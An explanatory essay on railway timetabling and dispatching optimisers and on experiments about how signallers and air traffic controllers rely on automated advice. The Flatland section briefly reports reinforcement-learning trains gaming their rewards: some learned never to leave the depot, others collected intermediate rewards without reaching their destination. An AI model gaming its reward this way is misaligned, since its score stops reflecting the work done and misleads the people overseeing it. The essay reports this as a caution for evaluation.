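A poor plan on a railway usually just makes trains late, because the signalling keeps them apart, whereas a poor plan from one of Bluebird's agents could bring aircraft too close together. Optimisers have a long record of building timetables but a much shorter one of helping dispatchers repair them after a disruption.

### The periodic timetable model

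Most European countries with dense railway networks run a cyclic timetable, which repeats every hour or two. Passengers find it easier to remember, and planners can design one cycle and copy it. The standard mathematical model is the periodic event scheduling problem, which Serafini and Ukovich published in 1989. *50 years of OR in railway timetabling and rolling stock planning* (Correia Duarte, Dauzère-Pérès and colleagues, 2025) sets out the model.

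Every arrival or departure is an event $i$ with a time $\pi_i$ within the period $T$, which is 60 minutes for an hourly timetable. Each constraint limits the time between two events:

$$l \le \pi_j - \pi_i + T\,p \le u$$

Here $l$ and $u$ are the shortest and longest times allowed, and $p$ is a whole number that corrects for the change of hour. If a train leaves at minute 55 and arrives at minute 12, the difference is −43, and setting $p = 1$ adds 60 to give the running time of 17 minutes.

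Constraints of this form can describe running times, station stops, passenger connections, the time a train needs to turn round at the end of its line, and the gaps between trains that share a track.

Suppose hourly trains run in opposite directions over a single track. Each takes 8 minutes, and planners want a 2-minute buffer between one train leaving the track and the next entering it. The first train leaves the western end at minute 0 and reaches the eastern end at minute 8, so the second train can leave the eastern end at minute 10 at the earliest. It must also be clear of the track 2 minutes before the next eastbound departure at minute 60. Since it takes 8 minutes, it must leave by minute 50. The constraint is

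$$10 \le \pi_2 - \pi_1 + 60p \le 50$$

If the first train moves to minute 55, the second can leave between minutes 5 and 45.

A connection can make this impossible. Suppose a third train reaches the eastern end at minute 0, and its passengers should have between 3 and 8 minutes to change to the second train. The second train would then have to leave between minutes 3 and 8, when the single track is still in use. If the third train arrives at minute 5 instead, the second can leave between minutes 10 and 13. But the third train may have other connections, and moving it can cause problems at a station a hundred kilometres away. If no timetable satisfies every requirement, the optimiser can show this, but someone still has to decide which requirement to give up.

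Small changes to the inputs can also be expensive. When a train runs out and back, its running and turnaround times must add up to a multiple of the timetable's period. With 50 minutes each way and at least 8 minutes to turn round at each end, the minimum is 116 minutes, so two trains can run an hourly service in a 120-minute cycle. If the running time rises to 53 minutes each way, the minimum becomes 122 minutes, so the cycle has to be 180 minutes and the company needs a third train.

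The values of $p$ make the problem hard because they determine which train goes first on each shared track, and every extra pair of trains can double the number of combinations. *Railway Timetabling from an Operations Research Perspective* (Kroon, Huisman and Maróti, 2007) describes CADANS, a Dutch program that uses constraint propagation. It fixes the time of one event, rules out the times this makes impossible for other events, and backtracks if an event has no times left. CADANS can usually schedule the whole Dutch network for one hour, up to 250 trains, in reasonable time. A crowded network can make this easier because, as Kroon explains in an article on the project, few possibilities remain for the other trains once CADANS has fixed some well-chosen ones.

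### The Dutch timetable of December 2006

Netherlands Railways (NS) had kept the same basic timetable since 1970, while the distance its passengers travelled each year nearly doubled. Expanding the network enough to cope would have cost an estimated €10 billion. NS and the rest of the Dutch railway sector instead decided to write a new timetable from scratch for about 5,500 trains a day. *The new Dutch timetable* (Kroon, Huisman and colleagues, 2009) describes the project, which used operations research (mathematical methods for planning complex work).

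Huisman (2009), in a summary also called *The New Dutch Timetable*, reports that the project began in June 2003. The team drew up ten line systems, each specifying which trains should run, where they should stop and how often. CADANS then produced an hourly timetable for each.

CADANS treats stations more or less as black boxes, so a second program, STATIONS, checks whether the trains can get through them. It lists every possible route for each train, marks the pairs of routes that conflict, and looks for one route per train with no conflicts. If it finds none, the planners have to change the timetable. The team then simulated punctuality and estimated passenger numbers, revenue, and the trains and crew needed, to calculate each timetable's expected profit.

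In March 2005 the board looked at the main figures for all ten timetables and preferred a combination of two, so the team made an eleventh, which became the real timetable. During 2006, staff extended it from a single hour to a full week. They chose the first and last trains of the day and the exceptions to the hourly pattern outside peak hours. Other optimisers then produced the schedules for trains and crew.

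The board had close to the best possible conditions for supervising an optimiser. It could compare complete alternatives and ask for one that was not on the list, which GridOptions' users cannot do. There were then 21 months to work out the details before any passenger used the new timetable. The board also did not have to check the arithmetic, because STATIONS and the simulation had already tested each timetable in different ways.

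The new timetable started on 10 December 2006. *The New Dutch Timetable*, published by INFORMS, the operations research society that gave the project its 2008 Edelman Award, reports that a record 87.0% of trains arrived within three minutes of schedule in 2007, up from 84.8% in 2006. Passenger demand rose by almost 15% on the lines that improved most. Kroon and colleagues put the extra annual profit at €40 million. Only about €10 million of this was new revenue, so most of the gain came from using trains and crew more efficiently.

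The 2.2-point gain in punctuality is harder to attribute to the timetable. It is a difference between one year and the next, and Dutch punctuality varied by about as much within 2006, from 86.5% in the first 13 weeks to 84.8% in an eight-week period that summer. Weather and broken infrastructure could account for some of the gain. But NS was also carrying more passengers than ever on almost the same tracks, which would normally make delays worse.

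A trial in the summer of 2006 on the Zaanlijn, between Den Helder and Amsterdam, gives better evidence for one part of the method. The line had been notorious for delays for several years. Timetables include slack, extra running time that lets a late train catch up, and the international guideline gives every trip the same percentage. Kroon and colleagues instead used an optimiser that simulates many days with small random delays and moves the slack to where it reduces average delay the most, without changing the total amount.

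| Trains on time, 2006 | Zaanlijn | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–13, original timetable | 79.4% | 86.5% |
| Weeks 22–29, slack moved | 85.4% | 84.8% |

The Zaanlijn went from 7.1 points below the national figure to 0.6 points above it. This result covers only one line over eight weeks, and winter may affect that line more than others, but the change is large. As its designers had expected, the new timetable worked better for small delays but gave no clear advantage during large disruptions, because a minute or two of slack makes little difference when a track is blocked.

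### Conflicts hidden by rounding

Trains may still conflict on the track even if the timetable has no conflicts in the model. Planting (2016) interviewed 16 employees of NS and ProRail, which manages the Dutch tracks, for *Potential of Microscopic Timetable Design in the Netherlands*. He found that planners worked in whole minutes and used standard headways of two to four minutes, depending on whether each train was stopping, starting or passing through. The actual minimum headway depends on the signals, the track and the speed and length of the trains.

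Planting ran the 2014 timetable for the Arnhem–Nijmegen area in a more detailed simulator. This revealed seven conflicts, totalling 207 seconds, that the standard headways had missed. It also showed that there was enough time in four supposed conflicts. He then built a timetable with times in seconds and headways calculated from the signalling, which had 37% fewer conflicts and 8% less delay in simulation.

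A conflict of 30 seconds would be hard to notice in a printed timetable because the times look regular. In operation, a train would brake for a yellow signal every hour for no obvious reason. An optimiser that plans in whole minutes could make such conflicts more common, because it would tend to pack trains as closely as the norms allow. Rerunning the optimiser would not help, because the norms are part of its constraints.

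### Changing a timetable by hand

Planners have to alter the finished timetable whenever engineers close a track, and optimisers have so far done little of this work. Looij (2017) reports that making an alternative hourly pattern for the Netherlands, and adjusting trains and crews to fit, took around 40 NS planners a full week. In their survey, Correia Duarte and colleagues describe the usual method as a rough change, such as moving a train by half an hour, followed by many small ones to remove the resulting conflicts. Removing the conflicts takes most of the time. Commercial software can find them, but Correia Duarte and colleagues knew of no commercial tool that could resolve them across a whole timetable.

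In a Norwegian prototype of such a tool, a planner edits the timetable without worrying about conflicts, and an optimiser looks for the closest timetable that works. The planner can then edit the result and run it again. This form of interactive optimisation, called re-optimisation, seems well suited to planners, who often know what they want to change but not what else will have to move. Planners on the Oslo–Trondheim line gave the prototype very good feedback, but that doesn't measure how well they caught its mistakes. Europe's Rail's *MOTIONAL D6.1* (2026) covers several more algorithms for track closures, as well as the usability of an optimiser for annual planning.

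### Britain's May 2018 timetable

Britain introduced a new timetable across large parts of its rail network in May 2018. The change caused major disruption, especially in the north and south-east of England, according to the *Inquiry into May 2018 network disruption* (2018) by the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR).

Network Rail, which owns the tracks and produces the national timetable, was supposed to publish the final May 2018 timetable twelve weeks before it took effect. Late electrification work in north-west England forced planners to rewrite a large part of it at short notice, and by February it was clear that Network Rail would miss the deadline. The industry kept to the May date, which left less time for the remaining work. In *ORR Inquiry into May 2018 timetable disruption*, written for the passenger watchdog Transport Focus, Dangerfield (2018) singles out the failure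 to postpone the change at that point.

Stephen Glaister, who chaired the inquiry, blamed over-optimism about recovering missed deadlines, which he said "left no time to uncover and fix problems". Rail Magazine's *Glaister report allocates widespread blame for timetable failures* also quotes him as saying that the planners were stretched when problems arose.

To run a conflict-free timetable, train companies must still assign particular trains and drivers to it, and drivers may only drive on routes they have learned. ORR found that neither Northern nor Govia Thameslink Railway, the two worst-affected companies, was properly aware of or prepared for the problems in delivering the timetable.

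The missed deadline could have been a warning. ORR opened an investigation in February, but only because passengers would not be able to plan their journeys. It later acknowledged that it could have asked whether the companies would have enough time to assemble trains and crews. It also found that responsibilities were unclear and that "Nobody took charge." Both the regulator and the transport department had accepted the industry's assurances too easily.

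The inquiry's main findings about May 2018 concerned organisations and deadlines rather than planning software. A good optimiser might have helped by producing a revised timetable in days, but drivers would still have needed just as long to learn new routes. Managers who know they can get a new timetable in days may also be tempted to keep changing their plans until later, which would use up the time saved. Setting a date by which the new timetable must be final, or the old one stays in force, would protect the time for checking better than faster software.

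ORR noted in its final report that the industry afterwards set up a programme office to manage the risks of preparing timetables, initially up to December 2019.

### Choosing which train waits

Rescheduling uses many of the same constraints as timetabling, but the clock is running. A dispatcher's software typically has a few seconds to calculate. For each pair of trains that need the same stretch of track, either the first leaves before the second enters or the other way round. The optimiser chooses the orders, and usually tries to minimise total lateness:

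$$\sum_i \max(0,\; t_i - T_i)$$

where $t_i$ is when train $i$ arrives and $T_i$ is when it should have arrived.

An invented example shows how much depends on this formula. An express is due to enter a stretch of track at 11:57 and take 7 minutes to cover it. A stopping train is due to follow at 12:00 and take 12 minutes. The trains must stay 3 minutes apart and cannot overtake each other. The express will not reach this stretch until 12:01.

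If the dispatcher holds the stopping train until 12:04, both trains arrive 4 minutes late, for a total of 8. If the stopping train goes first, it arrives on time at 12:12, but the express has to follow it and arrives at 12:15 instead of 12:04, 11 minutes late. The optimiser therefore holds the stopping train.

Now suppose the stopping train carries 600 commuters and the express carries 200 people. Holding the stopping train causes 3,200 passenger-minutes of delay, while letting it go first causes only 2,200. This reverses the best plan, although nothing on the track has changed. If 50 people on the express are hoping to catch the last ferry, the dispatcher may want to reverse the plan again.

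A dispatcher may reject the optimiser's first plan even when the calculation is correct, because the dispatcher is counting the passengers affected and the software is counting trains. This makes acceptance rates on railways difficult to interpret, since some rejections correct for a poorly chosen objective and others happen because the dispatcher relies too little on the software.

### Swiss and German dispatching tools

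Dispatchers at Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) use the Rail Control System, which monitors traffic in real time and offers routing options. It can also send speed advice to drivers, so that a train slows slightly and reaches a junction as it becomes free, rather than stopping at a red signal and accelerating again. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that such traffic management systems have traditionally relied on operations research.

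Deutsche Bahn has been adding machine learning to dispatching, including on Stuttgart's suburban network. Its automatic dispatching assistant is meant to provide better solutions faster when trains need new routes. Suburban networks are a sensible place to start because many lines often share one central tunnel, where a train entering out of order can delay dozens of others, and because the same kinds of conflict come up every day.

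Mussi and colleagues, who include staff of both companies, write that railways are looking at highly automated rescheduling and joint decision-making. With high automation, supervisors would only review the software's performance and adjust settings such as which trains have priority and how much delay is acceptable. In joint decision-making, dispatchers and software would each check the other's suggestions.

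Having the software check the dispatcher's idea is the more unusual part. The dispatcher proposes an action, such as holding a train, and the software works out which other trains this will delay. Dispatchers still have to think of solutions, which keeps that skill in use, while the software predicts the delays, the task people find hardest. This would take longer than approving a ready-made plan, so it may suit a blocked track better than the first minute after an accident.

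Neither company appears to have published how often its dispatchers accept the software's suggestions, or how often the rejected suggestions would have been better. The control systems presumably record most of the data needed to calculate both.

### The Flatland competitions

Much of the public research on learned dispatching uses Flatland, a simplified grid-based railway simulator that SBB developed with the competition company AIcrowd. SBB runs more than 10,000 trains a day, and a full simulation of its network is too slow for training software by trial and error. *Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and Laurent, 2020) presents the simulator as a way to experiment faster.

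*Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, 2021) describes the second competition, which Deutsche Bahn and the French railway SNCF also sponsored. Each train starts at one station and has to reach another. At each step it can go forward, turn left or right at a switch, or stop, but it cannot reverse. If two trains meet head-on, both are stuck for the rest of the run, as is any train that has to get past them. Trains also break down at random for 20 to 50 steps.

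With $n$ trains and a time limit of $t_{max}$ steps, the score is

$$s = 1 - \frac{\sum_i t_i}{n\,t_{max}}$$

where $t_i$ is the number of steps train $i$ takes, or the full limit if it never arrives. If ten trains each take 125 steps out of a possible 500, the score is 0.75. If two of them get stuck, it drops to 0.60.

Entrants had ten minutes to plan each railway and ten seconds for every step after that. Their final score was the sum of their scores on all the railways they solved in eight hours, and the railways became steadily harder. Fast programs therefore had an advantage even if their plans were no better.

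The best entries used operations research, and the winner treated the task as multi-agent path finding, which means finding routes for many moving things without collisions. *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the winning team's own account, describes a program that first plans the trains one at a time, each avoiding those already planned. It then repeatedly removes a few trains and replans them to see if the overall plan improves. When a train breaks down, the others keep to their planned order at each point on the track, so they may have to wait but do not block each other head-on. The program could plan for thousands of trains in a few minutes.

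Reinforcement learning did less well, and the teams that used it had to simplify the problem considerably for their agents. They showed each train only the next few junctions along its possible routes and ignored stretches of track where there was nothing to decide. The best of these teams also limited how many trains could be on the network at once, a rule experienced dispatchers would recognise.

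Choosing the rewards was also awkward. If the penalties for bad behaviour were too strict, trains could learn never to enter the network, because a train that stays in the depot cannot block other trains. If the reward for an intermediate goal was too generous, trains could collect it repeatedly without reaching their destination. A dispatching agent's score therefore needs checking against what the trains did.

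The competition was a fair test of the methods available in 2020, but on a very simple railway. All trains moved at one cell per step, there were no dead ends, and trains had no timetable and only had to arrive as soon as possible. Later versions added departure and arrival times. Machine learning has improved greatly since 2020, so the ranking is weak evidence of which method would win today.

Newer work often combines the two approaches or gives the learning more structure. Correia Duarte and colleagues report that a reinforcement learning method from 2021 beat existing methods on some public test cases for periodic timetables. That method built on earlier work by other researchers, who had rewritten the task as a logic problem. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) proposes a "semi-hierarchical" form of reinforcement learning for rescheduling. In hierarchical methods generally,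 one part of the agent makes broad decisions and another fills in the detail. This suits trains because most of the track involves no decision.

### Why interlocking prevents most collisions

In the Flatland simulator, trains that meet get stuck but do not crash. Real railways largely prevent collisions with interlocking, signalling logic that blocks conflicting routes. A dispatcher or a program can only request a route. Before the signal clears, the interlocking checks that the track ahead is empty, the points (the movable rails that steer a train) are locked in the right position, and no other train has a conflicting route. It then keeps the points locked until the train has passed.

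If an optimiser sends two trains towards the same single track from opposite ends, the interlocking grants whichever request comes first and refuses the other, so the second train waits at a red signal. This happens whether the bad plan came from a tired dispatcher, a coding error or a neural network, because the interlocking checks requests independently of whatever produced them. Engineers have already tested it thoroughly for that purpose. Many railways also have equipment that automatically brakes a train if it passes a red signal.

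However, staff can bypass the interlocking. When a signal or detector fails, dispatchers have to be able to authorise trains past a red signal so that traffic can continue. Near Bad Aibling in Bavaria in February 2016, a dispatcher wrongly gave such an authorisation while another train was approaching on the same single track, and 12 people died. Equipment failures are one of the main reasons for rescheduling, so dispatchers may most need a new plan when the protection is weakest. An optimiser could reduce this risk by counting the manual authorisations each plan requires and avoiding plans that need many.

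Interlocking also does nothing about several other harms:

- **Overcrowding.** If 80 people a minute arrive on a platform with a train every ten minutes, about 800 are waiting when each train comes in. If the software cancels one train, 1,600 will be waiting for the next. A formula that only adds up the lateness of the trains that run would count the cancelled one as zero, so the plan might even look like an improvement.
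- **Stranded trains.** The interlocking holds a train wherever the track ahead is occupied, even in a tunnel or in the middle of nowhere. Passengers may eventually let themselves out. In March 2018, passengers left stranded trains near Lewisham in south London and climbed down onto tracks that were still open to traffic, with the electric rail live.
- **Track workers.** Interlocking detects trains but not people. Workers often depend on an agreement with the signaller to keep trains off a line, and the signaller has to remember it or place a reminder on the controls. If the optimiser doesn't know about the agreement, it may plan to use what appears to be a conveniently empty track.

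An optimiser can take all three into account if someone adds them to the model, for example with a limit on waiting passengers or a rule that no train may enter a tunnel unless it can leave again. Until then the dispatcher has to spot them, and they are easy to miss on a screen that shows trains and minutes. Safety law partly determines what evidence the railway must produce about them.

### British signallers and automatic route setting

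The best evidence on how railway operators rely on automation comes from Britain, where signallers have worked for decades with Automatic Route Setting (ARS). ARS reads the timetable, tracks the trains and requests routes for them from the interlocking. When trains conflict, it uses built-in rules to decide which goes first. It acts without the signaller's approval, and the signaller watches and steps in if necessary. The main danger is therefore an omission error, where ARS makes a poor choice and nobody notices in time. Nora Balfe and colleagues studied this in three ways.

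*Development of Design Principles for Automated Systems in Transport Control* (2012) reports long interviews with ten users of automatic route setting (ARS). Signallers generally had a poor understanding of ARS and could not predict well what it would do, but they had worked out mostly successful ways of controlling it. A new signaller would have to learn these methods from colleagues, which is a drawback of ARS. The paper uses the interviews and earlier literature to develop 12 design principles for automation.

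*Impact of Automation* (2015) describes an experiment in which signallers handled normal and disrupted traffic with three levels of automation. They set every route themselves, used a simpler system that sent trains along predefined paths, or had Automatic Route Setting (ARS) set the routes from the timetable. The more automation they had, the lower they rated their workload, including during disruption. Performance varied least between signallers when they used ARS. The simpler system provided much of the benefit and would probably cost less.

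This does not refute the lumberjack effect, which predicts that more automation makes things worse when the automation fails, because the disruption was to the traffic and not to ARS. A signaller who finds the work easier is not necessarily better prepared for ARS to start making bad decisions.

*Understanding Is Key* (2018) reports 90-minute observations of experienced signallers at four signalling centres. The researchers sorted what the signallers did into five categories and compared this with a questionnaire on trust in the automation. Some signallers stepped in far more than others, even when their workstations and traffic were very similar. Groups that differed in how often they stepped in also differed significantly on some aspects of trust. The strongest factor in trust was whether signallers felt they understood the automation, whereas laboratory studies usually find that its reliability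 and competence matter most.

That result makes sense for people who have used the same system for years. They already know roughly how often it goes wrong, so they benefit more from knowing when it will. It also suggests that railways should explain to dispatchers how a new optimiser ranks trains, including the awkward cases, before worrying too much about its average performance. The study is observational, though, so it is also possible that stepping in often teaches signallers more about ARS.

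None of the three studies can show how much signallers over-relied on ARS. A signaller who never intervenes may be inattentive, or may have judged correctly that ARS was doing fine. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know which of ARS's decisions were bad. They could replay recorded traffic through a modern optimiser, identify the ARS decisions that caused the most avoidable delay, and count how many the signallers had overridden.

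## Experiments on controllers who receive wrong or unfamiliar advice

The signaller studies could not measure over-reliance because nobody had recorded which of the automation's decisions were poor. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher knows which advice is wrong and so can measure over-reliance.

Air traffic researchers have run many such experiments, mostly on finding and resolving conflicts. They have found that people miss more conflicts when an aid that usually works goes wrong. Controllers also reject safe advice, in one experiment even when it was a replay of their own earlier solution.

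### Following wrong advice

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports a test of experienced controllers in simulated "free flight", where pilots choose their own routes and the controller steps in only if aircraft get too close. When an automated aid gave reliable warnings of conflicts, controllers performed better than without it and had less mental workload. When the aid was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than when they worked without it.

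In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, Trapsilawati and colleagues tested an aid that suggested how to resolve conflicts between aircraft. The 24 participants worked in either medium or high traffic. Each worked with a reliable aid, with no aid, and with two unreliable versions that differed in how soon a secondary conflict would follow. Participants did better with the aid than without it, even when it was unreliable. They trusted the unreliable versions less than the reliable one but depended on them just as much.

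Both results can be true, because an aid can raise average performance while making people perform worse when it fails. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues measured the two effects separately in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*. Their 24 participants were psychology students and community volunteers with an average age of 22. Each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would come too close, half of them with an aid that was right 90% of the time, so each person received 120 wrong recommendations.

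| | With the aid | Similar decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the aid was right | 94% | 89% |
| Correct answers when the aid was wrong | 73% | 89% |

Wrong advice raised the error rate from 11% to 27%. Overall accuracy with the aid was still about 92%, three points higher than without it, because the advice was right 90% of the time and people were then 94% accurate. Evaluators who looked only at the average would have recommended the aid without seeing the extra errors its wrong advice caused. They would also have missed how little the people added, since copying the aid every time would have given 90% accuracy.

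If people always responded in the same way to right and wrong advice, the aid would stop helping once its reliability $r$ fell below the point where

$$94r + 73(1-r) = 89$$

which is about 76%. The experiment in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) showed a similar pattern, in which a highly reliable aid made people more accurate but a less reliable one left them no more accurate than having no aid. In practice people would probably lean less on an aid they knew to be poor. The threshold also counts all errors equally, whereas a missed conflict is far more dangerous than a false alarm.

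The participants who gained most from correct advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice (correlation 0.79). This suggests that they differed mainly in how much they relied on the aid, rather than in how well they could tell good advice from bad.

### How advice changes a decision

Wrong advice also slowed participants down. When they rejected it and answered correctly, they took 2.48 seconds on average, compared with 2.02 seconds for similar decisions without the aid. Correct advice did not make them faster.

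Strickland and colleagues explain this with a model in which evidence for "conflict" and evidence for "no conflict" build up separately, like two runners in a race. Each starts at a level $a$ and grows at a rate $v$ until it reaches a threshold $b$, which takes

$$t = \frac{b-a}{v}$$

The person gives whichever answer reaches the threshold first. The starting levels and rates vary randomly between decisions, so the wrong answer sometimes reaches it first.

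Advice can make evidence build up faster for the answer it favours or slower for the other one. Suppose the aircraft are in conflict, and the controller chooses whichever answer's evidence first reaches a threshold of 100 points, starting from zero. Without advice, evidence for "conflict" grows by 50 points a second and evidence for "no conflict" by 30, so the controller chooses "conflict" after 2 seconds. If wrong advice slows "conflict" to 40 points a second, the controller still chooses it, but after 2.5 seconds, and random variation is more likely to bring "no conflict" to the threshold first. If the advice instead speeds up "no conflict" to 60 points a second, the controller chooses the wrong answer after about 1.7 seconds.

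The results fitted the first pattern much better. The advice mainly suppressed the opposite answer, so participants still needed evidence from the screen before they could respond and were not simply copying the aid.

However, the experiment gave them strong reasons not to. Wrongly accepting advice cost nine times as much of their bonus as wrongly rejecting it, and the instructions warned that the penalty was much larger. Participants also learned of every mistake immediately, whereas a controller who accepts a poor recommendation at work may never find out if the aircraft pass safely. The task also had no borderline cases, since each pair of aircraft would pass either within 1.5 nautical miles of each other or at least 8.5 nautical miles apart.

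### Highlighting conflicts and resolving them

Software can also fail by missing a conflict, which leads to omission errors. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 204 students. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would conflict. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Over three half-hour sessions, both versions dealt with 24 conflicts and missed the same six.

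The two groups caught a similar share of the missed conflicts, but the students whose software resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to do so. In that time, two airliners flying head-on would get more than three nautical miles closer. This partly supports the lumberjack effect. The expected benefit was less clear, because the students' workload was not significantly lower when the software did more.

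Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students every three minutes how they felt. Students were less likely to catch a conflict the software had missed when their workload or fatigue was above their own average, and more likely to catch one when their trust in the software was above average. But an earlier experiment by the same group, with the same kind of students and nearly the same task, had linked rising trust to slower responses. It is therefore too early to build a system that adjusts itself to an operator's reported trust.

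A related experiment with 192 participants tested whether highlighting could help people supervise software that resolves conflicts. Some participants had only a highlighter, some had only the conflict-resolving software, and others had both. The automation failed only once for each participant. The comparison group had only the resolving software, which failed.

| What the participant had | What failed | Misses compared with resolving software alone |
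|---|---|---|
| Highlighter and resolving software | Resolving software | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Highlighter and resolving software | Both | 15 points more |
| Highlighter only | Highlighter | 42 points more |

With a working highlighter, participants also detected the failure 23.6 seconds sooner. But those whose highlighter failed seem to have stopped looking for conflicts it had not marked. The simplest tool, which left every decision to the participant, produced the worst result. Even a modest degree of automation can therefore be unsafe if it controls where people look.

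Whether to add a highlighter depends on how often it would fail together with the resolving software. If a share $q$ of the software's failures coincide with a highlighter failure, adding the highlighter changes misses by $-8(1-q) + 15q$ percentage points, so it reduces misses only if $q$ is below about 35%. This figure is rough because the data include only one failure per participant. Joint failures matter for any planning tool, though, and they will be common if one wrong forecast feeds both the plan and the warning colours.

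### Rejecting a replay of one's own solution

Controllers have a reputation for rejecting automation, which means they can lose the benefit of good advice. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) investigated whether controllers would accept automation more readily if it solved problems as they do. Strategic conformance is how closely an aid's apparent way of solving a problem matches the operator's own.

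No software could imitate a controller perfectly, so the researchers used recordings. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland, including three trainees near the end of their training, first resolved conflicts by hand. Each of four basic traffic situations came up four times, rotated and with different place names so that they would not recognise it.

In the last week of the four-week study, the controllers saw the same situations again, with advice they believed came from software. Half of the advice repeated the controller's own solution. The other half came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict safely but differently, for example by turning the other aircraft.

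Controllers accepted advice more often, agreed with it more and responded faster when it was their own solution rather than a colleague's. They still rejected about 25% of their own solutions, or roughly 32 of the 128 presented (eight to each of 16 controllers).

Controllers who rejected replays of their own solutions were not necessarily prejudiced against machines. Many conflicts have several good answers, and a controller can reject one safe solution because another looks slightly better that day. This does little harm if the replacement is just as safe. Some replays were also inexact because they averaged a controller's solutions over several attempts.

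In a follow-up study with 14 Swedish controllers, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three possible reasons for the rejections (*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*).

The first was that controllers are inconsistent. All 14 resolved the same conflict by hand four times. Half turned the aircraft they were controlling behind the other one at least three times, four turned it in front at least three times, and three did each twice. They were much less consistent about details, and only three consistently turned the same aircraft in the same direction. A controller can therefore have a recognisable style and still dislike an exact copy of their own solution from last month.

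Bias against machines was the second possible reason. Five experienced controllers received advice labelled as coming from a human controller or from automation. They accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, so the label could hardly have affected acceptance. In questionnaires, they rated the "human" solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although there was no real difference between the two sets of solutions. Two also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

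The third was that the display did not make the reasons for the advice clear enough. Nine trainees used a basic display and a more informative one. They found the informative display much better for understanding the advice, but accepted the same amount of advice with both. They accepted 14 of 18 solutions in their own style and 12 of 18 in another style.

Inconsistency looks like the best explanation, though the experiment is too small to rule out the others. The experienced controllers' behaviour is more worrying than the original rejections. People who accept advice against their own judgement because they have had no reason to distrust it may also accept unsafe advice. The experiment could not test this because none of its advice was unsafe.

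### The MAHALO project

The European project MAHALO tested personalised advice with a larger group and added explanations. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports results from 32 experienced controllers, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The controllers first resolved 36 conflicts by hand, then received three types of advice. Personal advice followed the controller's own habits, group advice came from a machine-learning model trained on many controllers' solutions, and optimised advice came from a reinforcement learning model that did not account for their preferences.

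Each type came with three levels of explanation. The simplest display showed only a line for the new heading. The next added a diagram of safe headings and speeds. The fullest added text explaining the solution, including how far apart the aircraft would pass.

The controllers' agreement ratings varied by country and by conflict:

| | First conflict | Second conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Optimised advice rated above personal and group advice | No clear overall difference |
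| Sweden | Personal and optimised advice rated above group advice | Personal and group advice rated above optimised advice |

This is weak support for personalisation. The personal advice was also less personal than the term suggests. Six solutions per conflict were too few to train a model for each controller, so the researchers looked for patterns in the solutions and constructed the advice themselves. Most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned and in which direction, so their personal style was often unclear.

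The optimised advice differed between the countries as well. In Italy it came early and was designed to make the aircraft pass 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles apart. In Sweden it came much later and was designed to keep them more than 10 miles apart, twice the legal minimum. So the Italian and Swedish controllers may have reacted differently because they received different advice, rather than because they had different attitudes to optimisers.

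More explanation did not raise acceptance or agreement overall, and both tended to be slightly lower with it. This seems to be because controllers could see from the explanation the software's target distance between the aircraft. Those who preferred a similar distance tended to respond as well or better with more explanation, while those who preferred a different distance tended to change the advice more.

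This result did not support the project's original hypothesis that explanations would make responses more positive. But an explanation is still useful if it helps a controller see that advice does not suit them. British signallers trusted automation more when they felt they understood it, and the MAHALO results indicate that understanding a particular solution can also be a reason to reject it.

Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust a few settings, with the gap between aircraft as the obvious first choice. In this simple form of interactive optimisation, the controller would state a preferred gap once instead of correcting every heading, and the software could still find an efficient solution that keeps to that gap.

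Westin's thesis warns that personalising advice to match a controller's style can raise trust and acceptance regardless of how reliable the software is. The Swedish follow-up nevertheless proposes introducing new tools with advice close to the controller's style and moving towards better solutions as trust grows. This would probably make a tool easier to introduce, but controllers would come to trust it because its advice was familiar, before they had learned where it fails. Researchers could test this danger by giving controllers the same unsafe solution, in a familiar style for some and an unfamiliar style for others.

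### Displays that show the safe headings

MAHALO used a solution space diagram, which shows a controller every heading and speed available to an aircraft and marks those that would cause a conflict. The diagram does not depend on how the software chose its advice, so the controller can use it to check any proposed heading.

The marked zones come from simple geometry. Suppose another aircraft is a distance $d$ away, and the angle between the line joining the two aircraft and the direction of their relative motion is $\varphi$. If neither aircraft turns, they will pass at a distance of

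$$d_{\min} = d\sin\varphi$$

Two aircraft are in conflict if they will pass less than five nautical miles apart. When they are 20 miles apart, the diagram has to block directions of relative motion within about 14 degrees of the line joining them. At 50 miles, it blocks only those within about 6 degrees, so nearer aircraft produce wider blocked zones.

Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, tested whether people would notice when faulty data made the diagram wrong. Some of the diagram's data came from the aircraft's own position broadcasts, while the main screen showed radar positions. In half of the test scenarios, one aircraft's broadcast position lagged 7.5 nautical miles behind its true position. This shifted the aircraft's zone on the diagram and could make an unsafe heading look safe, and the advice contained the same error.

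The 16 participants were students and staff at Delft University of Technology who already knew the diagram but had never worked as controllers. Each received 16 pieces of advice, six of them wrong, and the software carried out each one after 30 seconds unless the participant rejected it. Half of the participants could also click on a zone to highlight the aircraft causing it, or point at an aircraft to highlight its zone.

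In the complex traffic scenario, participants with this feature were better at working out which aircraft had the wrong position and why, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. There was no significant difference in the simpler scenario. The groups also did not differ significantly in how much wrong advice they rejected. Both accepted a lot of it, and one person in each group accepted all six wrong recommendations.

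Many participants worked around a rule that let them steer an aircraft by hand only after responding to advice about it. They pressed "accept" to gain control, then gave the aircraft a different instruction. "Accept" was also the more convenient button. Their responses were therefore weak evidence of whether they believed the advice.

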